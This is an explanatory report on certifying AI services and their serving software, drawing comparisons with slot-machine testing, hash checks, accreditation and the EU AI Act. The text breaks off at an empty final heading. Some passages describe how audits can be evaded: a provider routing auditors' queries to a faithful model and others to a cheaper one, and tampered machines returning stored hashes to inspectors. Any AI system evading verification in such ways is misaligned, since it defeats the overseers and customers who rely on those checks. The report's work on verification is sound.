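# Certifying AI models and the software that serves them: independent testing and verified builds

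## What is being certified when an AI service is certified?

Product certification is a formal statement, by a body independent of the maker, that a product meets a written standard. Electrical appliances and slot machines go through it. To certify an AI service, an independent laboratory would test the AI model together with the software that runs it, and a certification body would decide whether that exact version meets the standard. Customers and regulators would then need a way to check that the service is still running the version that passed.

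It isn't obvious what a certificate for an AI service would cover, because the service includes more than the "model" people talk of certifying. The model's weights are a large file of numbers that training has fixed and that determine what the model computes. Users reach the model through a serving stack, meaning everything besides the weights that shapes an answer: the program that carries out the arithmetic (the inference engine), numerical libraries, a rule for picking words, standing instructions, filters and processors. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a method from the Chinese company Tencent for auditing AI providers, therefore examines a "served model instance", defined by the model family, the version, the numerical precision, the serving settings and the conventions of the programming interface. A change to any of these makes it a different service, even if its name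 stays the same.

### One request through the service

Suppose a customer of an online shop types "Where is my parcel?" into the shop's chatbot. The shop has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer does not see. Software joins the system prompt, any earlier conversation and the new question into one text, using a chat template that inserts special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary.

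The inference engine runs these numbers through the weights and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. Token $i$, with logit $\ell_i$, gets probability $p_i = e^{\ell_i/T} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}$, where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the engine takes the top token. Operators usually also limit which tokens can be chosen. Top-k keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold.

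The service then chooses the next token, a step called sampling. Suppose the candidates for the first word are "Your" with probability 0.6, "I" with 0.3 and "Let" with 0.1. A pseudorandom generator supplies a number between 0 and 1. If "Your" covers 0 to 0.6 and "I" covers 0.6 to 0.9, a draw of 0.72 selects "I". (Most engines instead add random noise to each score and take the highest total, which gives the same odds.) The generator's numbers only look random, since a starting number, the seed, fixes every later draw. Anyone who knows the scores, the settings and the seed can work out which token should have come next.

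The engine appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next token until the answer is complete. An output filter may then block or alter the text. If the model produces a tool call (a structured request to another program, such as the shop's parcel database), a parser must recognise the request and pass it on. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, stress that commercial services combine several models and filters, and that operators keep changing them after release.

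The hardware also belongs on the list. Processors round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*). The difference is usually harmless, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model outputs.

### Same weights, different behaviour

In August and September 2025, many users of Claude, an AI model made by the US company Anthropic, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three infrastructure bugs.

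One fault was in the sampler, the code that chooses each token. Anthropic serves Claude on several kinds of processor, including Google's TPUs, where some operations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit. These operations could give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from the list of candidates. Anthropic had worked around the symptom in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions for the TPU. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens quickly now sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed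 the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models.

A separate misconfiguration on the TPU servers gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. (Karvonen and colleagues' summary combines this bug with the previous one, which Anthropic describes separately.) The remaining bug sent some short requests to servers configured for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

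That was one company running its own model. The variation can be wider when a developer publishes its weights, because any provider may then build a serving stack around them and sell access under the model's name. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2, a model designed for heavy use of tools, and soon received complaints about tool calls. It responded with the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the replies with those of Moonshot AI's official service. The main score measures how closely the two agree on when to call a tool. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the provider's tool calls that the official service also made, and the share of the official service's calls that the provider also made.

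Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors scored only 61–72% on this kind of comparison. In Moonshot AI's results of 15 November 2025 for the K2-0905 version, the provider Groq scored 69.52% and Nebius scored 50.60%.

Some of those figures sound worse than they are. Because of sampling, repeated runs of the official service matched at only about 84% for K2-0905 and 76% for a later version, K2 Thinking. Moonshot AI therefore accepts scores above 80% and 73% respectively. A provider that scored 72.22% on K2 Thinking missed the threshold by less than one percentage point. Nebius differed much more, making 644 tool calls where the official service made 1,274.

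A low score alone is not enough to identify its cause. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the open-source inference engine vLLM, describes how a developer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and got 218 successful tool calls, against 1,286 from the official service. The engine had silently dropped a setting, so the prompt ended without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continued with plain text where it should have answered. The engine also converted empty messages into a format that the chat template could not handle, and its parser discarded otherwise valid tool calls if their identifiers had an unexpected form. After repairs to the chat template and its configuration, about 1,000 calls succeeded.

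Part of the remaining gap arose because vLLM lacked a component of Moonshot AI's own service called the Enforcer, which prevents the model from calling any tool that the current request does not offer. Kimi's later post *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many odd benchmark results to wrong temperature and top-p settings. The company worries that users cannot tell "model capability defects" from "engineering implementation deviations". Certifying only the weights would not help users tell them apart.

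### How a certificate can name an exact version

The name "Kimi K2" can refer to a service that makes 218 correct tool calls or one that makes 1,286, so a certificate needs a more precise identifier. Software engineers identify files by their hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any bit of the file changes. The common hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello", which differs by a single bit in the usual encoding, into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical. The vLLM developer also used a hash when advising users to take Kimi K2-0905 files newer than the version whose hash begins 94a4053e, since they could not have told from the model's name which chat template they had.

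A service consists of many files and settings, so the laboratory needs a list. A manifest is a signed list of the hashes and settings that make up a build, and the certified build is the exact set that the laboratory tested. For the shop's chatbot it might look like this, with invented values:

| Part of the build | Role | Entry in the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Determine the score of each token | Hash 9b41… |
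| Tokenizer and chat template | Turn the conversation into tokens | Hash e07c… |
| Inference engine and numerical libraries | Carry out the computation | Hash 51fa… |
| Sampler settings | Govern the choice of each token | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | Hash c83d… |
| Output filter | Blocks or alters answers | Hash 20b6… |
| Hardware | Runs everything above | Processor model and firmware version |

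The digital signature makes changes to the manifest detectable. The laboratory keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software computes a signature from the manifest and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. If an operator changes the temperature in the manifest from 0.6 to 0.7, the check fails, and the operator cannot produce a valid new signature without the private key.

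This establishes only that the holder of the key approved those exact entries. The laboratory may have tested badly, and the files on the list may not be running on any server. A hash also doesn't measure how much a change matters. Correcting a typing error in a comment gives a new hash, and so does quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision and may change the model's answers. Hashing a compiled engine doesn't show which source code it was built from. Engineers solve this with reproducible builds, which produce identical bytes whenever anyone repeats them from the same inputs.

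### Who vouches for the testers

Testing and certification are different jobs. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes testing as determining a product's characteristics by a specified method. A testing laboratory might report that a chatbot refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests. The certification body decides whether that is good enough by comparing the test results and other evidence with the standard, and issues the certificate if satisfied. It may also keep the product under surveillance afterwards to check that the certificate remains valid.

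Accreditation sits above both and is formal recognition by an authority that a laboratory or certification body is competent and impartial. *Why accredited providers are the right choice* (2022), from the UK accreditation body UKAS, explains that laboratories are accredited under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. The corresponding standard for bodies that certify products is ISO/IEC 17065. Accreditation applies only to a limited scope. *Certification and accreditation*, from the French accreditation body Cofrac, gives the example of an inspection body accredited for lifting machinery, which is not necessarily competent for pressure devices. Similarly, a laboratory accredited for testing office software would not have shown that it can test language models.

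Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17011, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*. The organisation named in that title replaced two older international associations on 1 January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. The chain of trust therefore runs from this international system to a national accreditation body, then to the laboratory and the certification body, and finally to the product.

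The chain is only as good as the standard at its end. Carnahan and Phelps recommend standards of performance over standards of design where possible. For example, a standard for water pipes should require them to withstand a given pressure and let the manufacturer choose the metal. A certificate for an AI build is an unusual combination of the two, because its standard would concern behaviour, but the manifest ties the result to one design, down to the last bit.

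### Three claims behind one certificate

A user who sees a certificate on an AI service will want to conclude that the answer on the screen came from a system that met the standard. That conclusion rests on three claims:

1. The tested version met the standard.
2. The version now running is the tested version.
3. This output came from the running version.

They need different evidence, because any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

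Suppose a laboratory had tested a build of Claude in late August 2025, faulty sampler included, with the kind of tests Anthropic used at the time. Anthropic admits that its own evaluations missed the problems users had noticed, partly because Claude can often get back on track after a single error, so the laboratory could easily have certified the build. Even if every server had matched the manifest and every answer had come from those servers, the build would still have fallen short of the standard. A milder version of the problem can occur when the laboratory makes no mistake. Carnahan and Phelps imagine an electrical safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but omits the heating element, so a pot could honestly pass and still be dangerous.

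The version a provider runs may differ from the one that was certified. Suppose a laboratory tests Kimi K2 on Moonshot AI's own stack, with the Enforcer in place, and a provider then serves the same weights on an unrepaired copy of vLLM. The laboratory's findings still hold for the stack it tested, and the answers do come from the provider's server, but nobody has certified what that server is running. The provider may have meant no harm, though Wu and colleagues also list less innocent possibilities, such as an undisclosed quantized copy or another model served under the requested name. The model name returned with an answer is only the provider's own claim. Wu and colleagues add that outside queries can show that behaviour has drifted from a trusted reference, but cannot prove which component changed or whether anyone intended the change. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement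 about which software a distant machine has loaded, offers more direct evidence.

Anthropic's routing bug shows how an output can have the wrong origin. If inspectors had visited the ordinary Sonnet 4 servers on August 31 and found the certified build on every one, they would still have missed the requests going to other servers, which were roughly one in six in the worst hour. Follow-up questions tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than average. An operator could also misroute requests on purpose. Wu and colleagues describe selective routing, in which a provider recognises an auditor's questions, answers those with the faithful model and sends everyone else to a cheaper one.

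Some methods have the provider send a compact record of the model's internal calculations along with the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this record does not by itself prove that the model wrote the text, because a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run it through the correct model afterwards, and obtain a valid record. Their own method, Token-DiFR, uses the sampling seed to check the choice of each token.

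Reuel and colleagues sketch a scheme that would link the running version and the individual output to the audit. Secure hardware would issue a certificate for the exact pipeline that the auditor had examined, and a public registry would store it. A user could then request a certificate with each answer and compare it with the one in the registry. A mismatch would mean that the answer came from a pipeline that nobody had evaluated. The certificates would still match if the auditor had overlooked a fault, so the quality of the testing remains a separate question. Operators may also change their pipelines more often than auditors can examine them, a problem that Reuel and colleagues leave open.

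## How is the software in slot machines certified and checked in use?

Slot machines have gone through independent testing and hash checks for decades. Most are now computers that run Windows or Unix. Toms writes in *GAT*, a 2023 white paper from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), that manufacturers began moving from electromechanical to digital machines in the 1980s. Criminals then found ways to change the software and steal from casinos without the manufacturer, the casino or the regulator noticing.

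Manufacturers, laboratories and regulators responded with a system of "signatures", which in this industry are usually plain hashes of program files, not digital signatures made with a private key. The laboratory records the hash of the program it tested, and an inspector can later compare it with the hash of the program in the casino.

Regulators still make the final decision. In Nevada, a manufacturer normally gets a laboratory's certificate before applying to the Gaming Control Board, according to the Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026). The Board's staff review the submission, may require a trial in a casino, and charge the manufacturer $200 per hour against a deposit of at least $13,000. Under an alternative route, a new machine can enter casinos on a limited trial before a laboratory has certified it, but it must be certified before final approval.

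The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires laboratories that test gaming devices to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025. A laboratory and its staff may not have a financial interest in a manufacturer or casino operator, or help design a game. The Board approves the test methods in advance, and the laboratory signs its results under penalty of perjury.

Some regulators adopt standards that GLI itself wrote. One is GLI-11, its standard for gaming devices. GGB News' *Gaming Laboratories International Releases Updated Gaming Devices Standard* reports that GLI sent a draft of version 3.0 to thousands of regulators, suppliers, operators and trade associations for comment. The Maine Gambling Control Unit made version 3.0 part of its technical requirements for bingo. GLI-19 covers online gambling, and GLI (2026) has proposed a new version that separates technical requirements,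 which a laboratory can certify, from internal controls, which an auditor can examine. For example, a laboratory can certify that a server records every login, but only an audit of the operator can show whether anyone reads the records.

### From source code to tested program

In its submission requirements, GLI (2016) asks the manufacturer for the hardware and its schematics, two identical copies of all program storage, the complete source code, the payout calculations and the manuals. It also asks for the compiler and any other tools needed to turn the source code into a working program. A manufacturer with an unusual development system has to lend GLI the computer as well.

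GLI needs the tools because a dishonest manufacturer could submit clean source code alongside a program built from something else. GLI therefore compiles the source code itself and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the manufacturer's file. If the hashes match, the manufacturer's program came from the source code that the reviewers read. This check requires a reproducible build, but compilers often write the date and time into the program, so two builds of the same source code can differ. GLI requires the manufacturer to provide a way around this.

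GLI may instead watch the manufacturer compile the program and take the hashes during the build. This requires more trust, because GLI does not repeat the build independently. Nevada requires the laboratory to attest that the source code it reviewed produced software "materially identical" to the production software it tested, which is a looser condition than identical bytes. Even a perfect match does not rule out a compiler that inserts the same hidden code into both copies.

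The reviewers then read the code. *Gaming Device Control Programs*, from the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO) in Canada, sets out what they must look for. They trace the program from its call to the random number generator through to the outcome, and check that nothing in between alters or bypasses the random result. They account for every other use of the generator, such as shuffling cards or picking a bonus. They also look for cheat codes and "Easter eggs", hidden features that programmers sometimes leave in the code. An accredited laboratory can do this review, but Ontario also accepts a review by people the supplier has authorised, if they did not help develop the machine.

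Nevada's rules focus on "control programs", meaning software that affects whether a player wins or loses or that handles closely related functions such as accounting and errors. The definition excludes graphics and sound unless the player needs them to understand the game.

### Computing the payout percentage

Nevada requires every wager on a slot machine to have a theoretical payout of at least 75% of the amount wagered. The laboratory can calculate this figure without playing. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and pays $a_i$, and the player wagers $w$, the payout percentage is

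$$R = \frac{1}{w}\sum_i p_i a_i.$$

A hypothetical slot machine has three reels, each with 20 stops. Each reel has one seven, three bars and five cherries, and the other stops are blank. There are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations, all equally likely. A game costs one credit.

| Winning combination | Number of combinations | Prize in credits | Total paid over all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sevens | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
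| Three bars | 27 | 80 | 2,160 |
| Three cherries | 125 | 30 | 3,750 |

If each combination came up once, players would pay in 8,000 credits and receive 6,910, so the payout percentage is 86.4%. Cutting the prize for three cherries from 30 credits to 20 would lower the percentage to 70.8%, and the machine would fail.

GLI asks manufacturers for the inputs to this calculation: the sequence of symbols on each reel, the number of ways to make each winning combination, and every prize. The result is exact if all 8,000 combinations are equally likely, which depends on the random number generator.

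### Testing the random number generator

Ontario requires the generator's output to be uniform, independent and unpredictable. Uniformity means that every value is equally likely. Independence means that earlier values don't change the odds of later ones. Unpredictability is a stronger requirement, because even an adversary who has watched the machine, and perhaps read its code, should be unable to work out what comes next.

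A standard test of uniformity is the chi-squared test, which measures how far the observed counts are from the expected ones. If the laboratory observes value $i$ a total of $O_i$ times and expected $E_i$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

Suppose a game picks one of four symbols with equal probability. In 10,000 draws, the laboratory expects each symbol 2,500 times, and it counts 2,540, 2,470, 2,515 and 2,475. The differences are 40, −30, 15 and −25, so the chi-squared statistic is (1,600 + 900 + 225 + 625) / 2,500 = 1.34. A fair generator stays below 7.81 in 95% of such tests, so this one passes. If one symbol had come up 2,650 times and the others 2,450 times each, the statistic would be 12.0 and the generator would fail.

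The 95% level comes from the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026). At that level, a fair generator fails about one test in twenty by chance. Machines that take their randomness from a physical source must keep repeating the test on their most recent 10,000 outcomes, and the machines stop only after two failures in a row.

Other regulators use 99%, which makes the test more lenient. It raises the threshold in the four-symbol example to 11.34, so a slightly biased generator is more likely to pass. Testing more draws makes a small bias easier to detect. Suppose the true probability of one symbol is 25.5% when it should be 25%, and the other three share the loss. The bias adds only about 1.3 to the statistic over 10,000 draws, which is too little to notice, but about 133 over a million. This is why GLI requires so much data. For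 a game that draws five numbers between 1 and 49, it gives the example of a file with 51 million draws, and it warns that collecting the data may take from hours to months.

The chi-squared test checks uniformity, but a generator that repeated 1, 2, 3, 4 for ever would get a perfect score of zero. Laboratories therefore also use runs tests, which look at how long certain patterns continue, and serial correlation tests, which look for a relation between each number and the ones that follow it. AGCO's *Random Number Generator (RNG)* lists all of these among the tests a generator must pass at the 99% level. A US federal gaming rule reproduced by FindLaw sets the same level and lists similar tests.

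Passing statistical tests does not prove that a random number generator is unpredictable. The best-known collection of these tests is SP 800-22, from NIST (2010). Its abstract states that statistical testing "cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis", the study of how an adversary could break a system.

Saarinen's *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* illustrates the problem using generators described in the NIST document itself. One of them starts with 127 bits. Each new bit is then 0 if the previous bit equals the bit 127 places back, and 1 if they differ. The output passes the tests, yet anyone who has seen 127 consecutive bits can calculate every later bit by hand.

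The tests can also pass a good algorithm that somebody has used badly. Saarinen notes that standard cryptographic algorithms produce output that passes even when there is no secret seed, in which case anyone could reproduce the sequence. Whether a generator is unpredictable depends on its design and on who knows its seed, so someone has to examine both.

Saarinen called the document "actively harmful" and wanted NIST to withdraw it. NIST (2022) decided instead to revise it and to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators.

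Gambling regulators have moved towards examining the design of random number generators. Ontario requires software generators in newly developed control programs to be cryptographically strong, so that nobody can feasibly compute future values from past ones, and to take in fresh randomness from an outside source periodically. Nevada will require cryptographically secure generators in machines approved from 1 January 2027. For machines approved earlier, it requires only that the generator not start from the same fixed seed each time, keep running at an average of at least 100 cycles per second, and not draw numbers for future games.

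Nevada's new rule also requires the generator to pass a recognised collection of statistical tests, and it names NIST's as an option. That seems reasonable as long as nobody treats the tests as the security check. They can still catch errors in how a game uses its random numbers. Suppose a programmer turns a random number between 0 and 255 into one of 20 reel stops by dividing by 20 and keeping the remainder. Because 256 is not a multiple of 20, sixteen of the stops get 13 chances in 256 and the other four get only 12. The reel is biased even if the generator is flawless, and a chi-squared test on enough game outcomes will show the bias.

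### Checking machines in the casino

When the laboratory is satisfied, it identifies the build in its report. Nevada expects the report to include the version numbers, the configuration the laboratory tested, and normally the SHA-1 hash of every relevant file as it would appear after installation.

SHA-1 is an old hash function. Since 2017, researchers have been able to create pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest manufacturer could in principle prepare a harmless and a harmful version of a program that share a hash. It is much harder for an outsider to replace a program that has already been certified, because the new file would have to match an existing hash, and nobody has shown a practical way to do that.

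GLI's role largely ends with the report. GLI (2026) describes itself as both tester and certifier, working under ISO/IEC 17025 and 17065, and classifies its product certification scheme as type 1a. This means that the certifier examines one or more samples and certifies the product type, and no later surveillance of the products is required. GLI monitors how companies use its certification mark in publicity, and customers must report changes to a certified product. But under this scheme GLI does not visit casinos to check whether the machines still match the sample.

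Regulators and casinos have to check the software in slot machines. The Maine Gambling Control Board's *Slot Machine Testing and Certification*, for instance, requires every machine in use to match the exact specifications of the prototype that the laboratory tested. According to Toms, most jurisdictions also require a hash check when the software arrives, so that the casino installs what the regulator approved.

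Checking a machine after installation used to be laborious. An inspector took the machine out of service, switched it off, opened it and removed the storage medium. The inspector read the medium on separate equipment, compared the hashes, put everything back and resealed the compartment. Handling could damage the medium, and the machine sometimes had trouble restarting. The method's major advantage was that it did not rely on the machine's own software.

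### The Game Authentication Terminal

The Game Authentication Terminal, or GAT, makes inspection faster by having the machine compute the hashes of its own program files. It is a communications standard from the Gaming Standards Association, an industry body whose members include GLI. The inspector connects a laptop to the machine with a cable, without opening the sealed compartment, and requests the hashes. Software inside the machine computes them and returns them for comparison with the laboratory's list. This takes some time, so the inspector can start the process on one machine, go on to the next, and come back later for the results.

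The software being checked also produces the evidence used to check it. Toms objects that a competent hacker could take over a machine and program it to return the correct hashes. The altered machine could store the certified values and send them whenever an inspector asked, without computing anything.

Toms replies that the hashing code is part of the software, which the laboratory tested and inspectors verified on delivery, before installation. Regulators can also require an external check whenever software comes out of service.

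Only the external checks answer the objection, because the hacker changes the software after delivery, too late for the delivery check to catch. Those external checks are the old method that GAT was meant to make less necessary. Toms nearly admits this in a checklist for regulators, writing that GAT "does not constitute a third-party signature verification" and that it complements traditional verification rather than replacing it. Regulators whose rules demand third-party verification must change the rules before they can use GAT.

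GAT is still useful because it will find outdated versions, games that the regulator has not approved, and crude alterations that leave the hashing code unchanged. These are probably much more common than attacks that also rewrite the hashing code. A quick check can also cover far more machines than a slow one.

Nevada's technical standards make deception somewhat harder. Machines must support a keyed version of the hash, called HMAC, whose result depends on a key as well as the file. If the inspector picks a new key each time, the machine cannot reply with a stored answer. But an altered machine could still keep a clean copy of the certified program and hash that instead. Nevada also requires machines to search their rewritable storage for programs that should not be there, but software inside the machine performs this search too. Remote attestation tries to avoid relying on the software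 being checked by assigning the measurement to hardware that the main software cannot alter.

Machines must also check themselves without an inspector present. In Nevada, this happens whenever the power comes on, the game resets or someone opens the door. The check must finish before the control programs load, and a machine that fails it cannot be played until an attendant intervenes.

Some games keep part of their software on a central server, which may run for months without a restart. AGCO's *Verification of Critical Game Software* therefore requires operators of these systems, which it calls cGaming Systems, to authenticate the critical software immediately before startup, automatically at regular intervals during operation, and whenever the operator or the regulator asks. AGCO suggests comparing SHA-1 hashes with an encrypted master list. If the software fails an automatic check, it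 must stop safely and notify the operator. The system records every result in a report that nobody can alter and that AGCO can read. The server must also check the software on each player's terminal when the terminal connects, and disable the terminal after too many failures.

Nevada has a similar rule for server-based games, which requires a check at least every 24 hours and a log covering the previous 90 days. The state also requires at least two people to be present before anyone can get administrator access to the system. This guards against insiders with legitimate access, a danger that hashes cannot address.

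### The Harris case

Nevada's own regulator had such an insider, Ronald Harris. In the early 1990s he was one of only five people at the Nevada Gaming Control Board who reviewed electronic games, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’*.

The Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term* reports that Harris abused his position by secretly writing a program for the laptops that agents used to check slot machines in the field. When the agents ran a check, the program altered the machine so that it would later pay a jackpot to a player who knew what to do. By late 1994 Harris had also found a way to predict the results of certain electronic games without touching the equipment.

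In Atlantic City, New Jersey, an accomplice of Harris won $100,000 at keno, a lottery-like game. The casino became suspicious when the accomplice asked for cash and had no identification, and police arrested both men. A judge in Reno sentenced Harris to seven years in prison in January 1998. Prosecutors traced at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots in Nevada but said nobody knew the full amount.

Manufacturers had to give the regulator their confidential source code so that it could verify the games. New Jersey police said that Harris used such code to predict the keno numbers. Independent review carries this risk because anyone who can inspect a system closely also learns where it is weak. A cryptographically strong random number generator with a secret seed reduces the risk, since reading its source code does not reveal the next number. It does not address the risk from the inspection tool,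 which can connect to every machine and so could spread a fault to all of them. The Board changed its internal controls after the case.

### Voting machines and cryptographic modules

Voting machines in the United States go through a similar process. A federal agency, the Election Assistance Commission, accredits test laboratories and certifies voting systems against federal guidelines, though each state decides whether to require this certification. The laboratory compiles the reviewed source code under controlled conditions, with safeguards against tampering, to make a "trusted build". The official program comes from this supervised process, so nobody has to trust the manufacturer's copy. The laboratory also records the build's hashes, which officials can compare with those of the software on the machines before an election.

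Cryptographic modules are the components that encrypt data and manage secret keys. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information need modules validated under the standard FIPS 140-3 or its predecessor. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and NIST and its Canadian partner agency review the results and issue the certificates. FIPS 140-3 does not rely on the SP 800-22 tests. Saarinen explains that it instead requires random number generators to meet stricter standards for their design and for the physical source of their randomness.

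Laboratories can check the algorithms themselves with known-answer tests, in which they feed in a chosen input and confirm that the output exactly matches the published answer. The results are unambiguous because each input has one agreed correct output.

Even so, modules in recent years have often waited more than a year for a validation certificate. A vendor that finds a security flaw in the meantime may temporarily have to choose between selling the validated version and the repaired one. A developer that releases a new AI model every few months could not work with such a delay.

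### Why slot machines are easy to certify

Nevada forbids changes to an approved slot machine without the regulator's permission, so the code stays fixed and the hash in a laboratory's report can remain valid for years.

Laboratories can also calculate whether a machine meets the standard, because the payout percentage follows from the reels and the prizes, and reviewers can list every possible outcome before anyone plays. Regulators forbid machines to react to their own history. In Nevada a machine may not change any of its functions because of how much money it has actually kept, and in Ontario neither the size of the bet nor the history of play may influence the random source. Each game therefore repeats the same experiment, so millions of draws in the laboratory are good evidence about the next draw in the casino. A chatbot is supposed to react to what its user has written, so its test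 results do not carry over to new conversations as simply.

The payout of a skill game is harder to predict in a laboratory, because it depends partly on how well people play. Nevada's regulator accepts that the laboratory's figure may be wrong for real players, so it requires checks after approval. A machine that involves skill must calculate its actual payout percentage every 10,000 games and compare it with the theoretical one. If the two differ by more than 4% in three calculations in a row, the machine must stop.

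A slot machine is in a known place and has a serial number and a locked compartment. An inspector who distrusts its software can take out the storage medium and read it on other equipment. A customer of an AI service usually cannot tell which computer produced an answer, and so cannot remove its disk to check the software.

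## Who may certify AI systems, and what do current laws require?

Nevada's rules specify who may test a slot machine, what the laboratory must measure and which files its report must identify. The law on AI is much looser. No US state regulated who may conduct AI audits until California did in September 2026, according to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings. In most other states, anyone can choose a standard and sell AI certificates. Where governments require an outside check, it usually covers the developer's documents and procedures, and seldom whether the version in use is the version that passed.

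### A company, a product or a legal duty

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a company must have, among other things, an AI policy, a procedure for assessing risks, people with assigned responsibilities, and a routine for finding and correcting its mistakes. Before certifying the company, an auditor reads its procedures, interviews staff and checks records to see whether people follow them.

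Suppose the online shop with the parcel chatbot has such a certificate. The shop's procedure requires staff to test every new model and a manager to approve it. In March the chatbot runs on a model that refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests in the shop's test. In April the shop switches to a cheaper model that refused only 60. The staff ran the test, and the manager saw the result, accepted the risk in writing and approved the model. An auditor could well find that the shop followed its procedure in both months, and the certificate would stay valid even though the new model refused far fewer dangerous requests.

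The certificate has some value because bad decisions are probably rarer in a company where somebody has to look at the test result and sign. But it is evidence of how the company works, and a customer can't infer from it how any particular model behaves. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids certified companies to put the certification mark on a product, where buyers could mistake it for a product certificate.

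A test under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, concerns a particular product. The laboratory must use methods it has shown to be valid, identify the tested item unambiguously in its report, and state that the results relate only to that item. For an AI service, a manifest of hashes would be a natural way to identify the tested item.

ISO/IEC 17025 does not set a passing score for AI. An accreditation body might accredit a laboratory to measure how often a chatbot's answers agree with a set of reference documents. Customers could then trust the measurement, but they would still need a standard that defines a good enough score, and some reason to think that agreement with those documents was the right thing to measure.

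A legal conformity assessment compares the product, and often the maker's procedures, with statutory requirements. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* warns that AI assurance services are not interchangeable and advises buyers to ask what the assessor examines, against which requirements, who does the work, and who will recognise the certificate. Buyers should also ask whether anyone checks that the assessed version is the one in use.

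### Who assesses high-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI systems mainly by what people use them for. A program that ranks job applicants is "high-risk" because it affects who gets work. The operator of the parcel chatbot, which is not high-risk, mainly has to tell customers they are talking to a machine. High-risk systems must go through a conformity assessment before they reach the market, with requirements covering risk management, the quality of training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

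For most of these systems, the company that makes the system also assesses it.

| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and border control | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
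| AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the law on that product names, which may be a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments under EU law. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a product that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. If no such standards exist for a biometric system, the provider must have a notified body assess it. If the police or immigration authorities are to use the system, a public supervisory authority does the assessment instead.

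Under the self-assessment procedure in Annex VI of the Act, the provider first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. The maker of a hiring program therefore judges for itself whether the program complies, although regulators can investigate afterwards.

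### The Annex VII procedure

Under the Annex VII procedure, the provider gives a notified body a description of its quality management system, including how it designs, tests and updates its AI. It also submits the technical documentation for the particular system. The notified body assesses the management system first. It then studies the technical documentation and may examine the provider's training and testing data. If the provider's own tests are unconvincing, the notified body carries out tests itself.

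The notified body can also demand access to the trained model, including its weights, but only after it has exhausted every other reasonable means of checking. GLI, by contrast, gets a slot machine's source code at the outset. A successful provider receives a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The name is accurate, because the notified body may have reached its decision largely by reading documents.

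For the listed high-risk uses, a certificate lasts up to four years and can be renewed after a reassessment. In the meantime, the notified body periodically audits the provider to see whether it still follows its approved quality management system, and may run further tests on the AI system during these audits. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance. (Some changes require a new assessment, a matter that turns on the legal idea of a "substantial modification".)

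The Act comes fairly close to requiring a check on the deployed version. The certificate must identify the AI system and, where applicable, include the information needed to control it while in use. A notified body could meet this rule by listing the hashes of the certified build, and an inspector could later compare them with the files on a server. But the Act doesn't mention hashes or require anyone to make the comparison. A provider that quietly served a quantized copy would break its duty to report changes if the copy performed worse, but an audit of its procedures might not reveal this.

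### A delayed start

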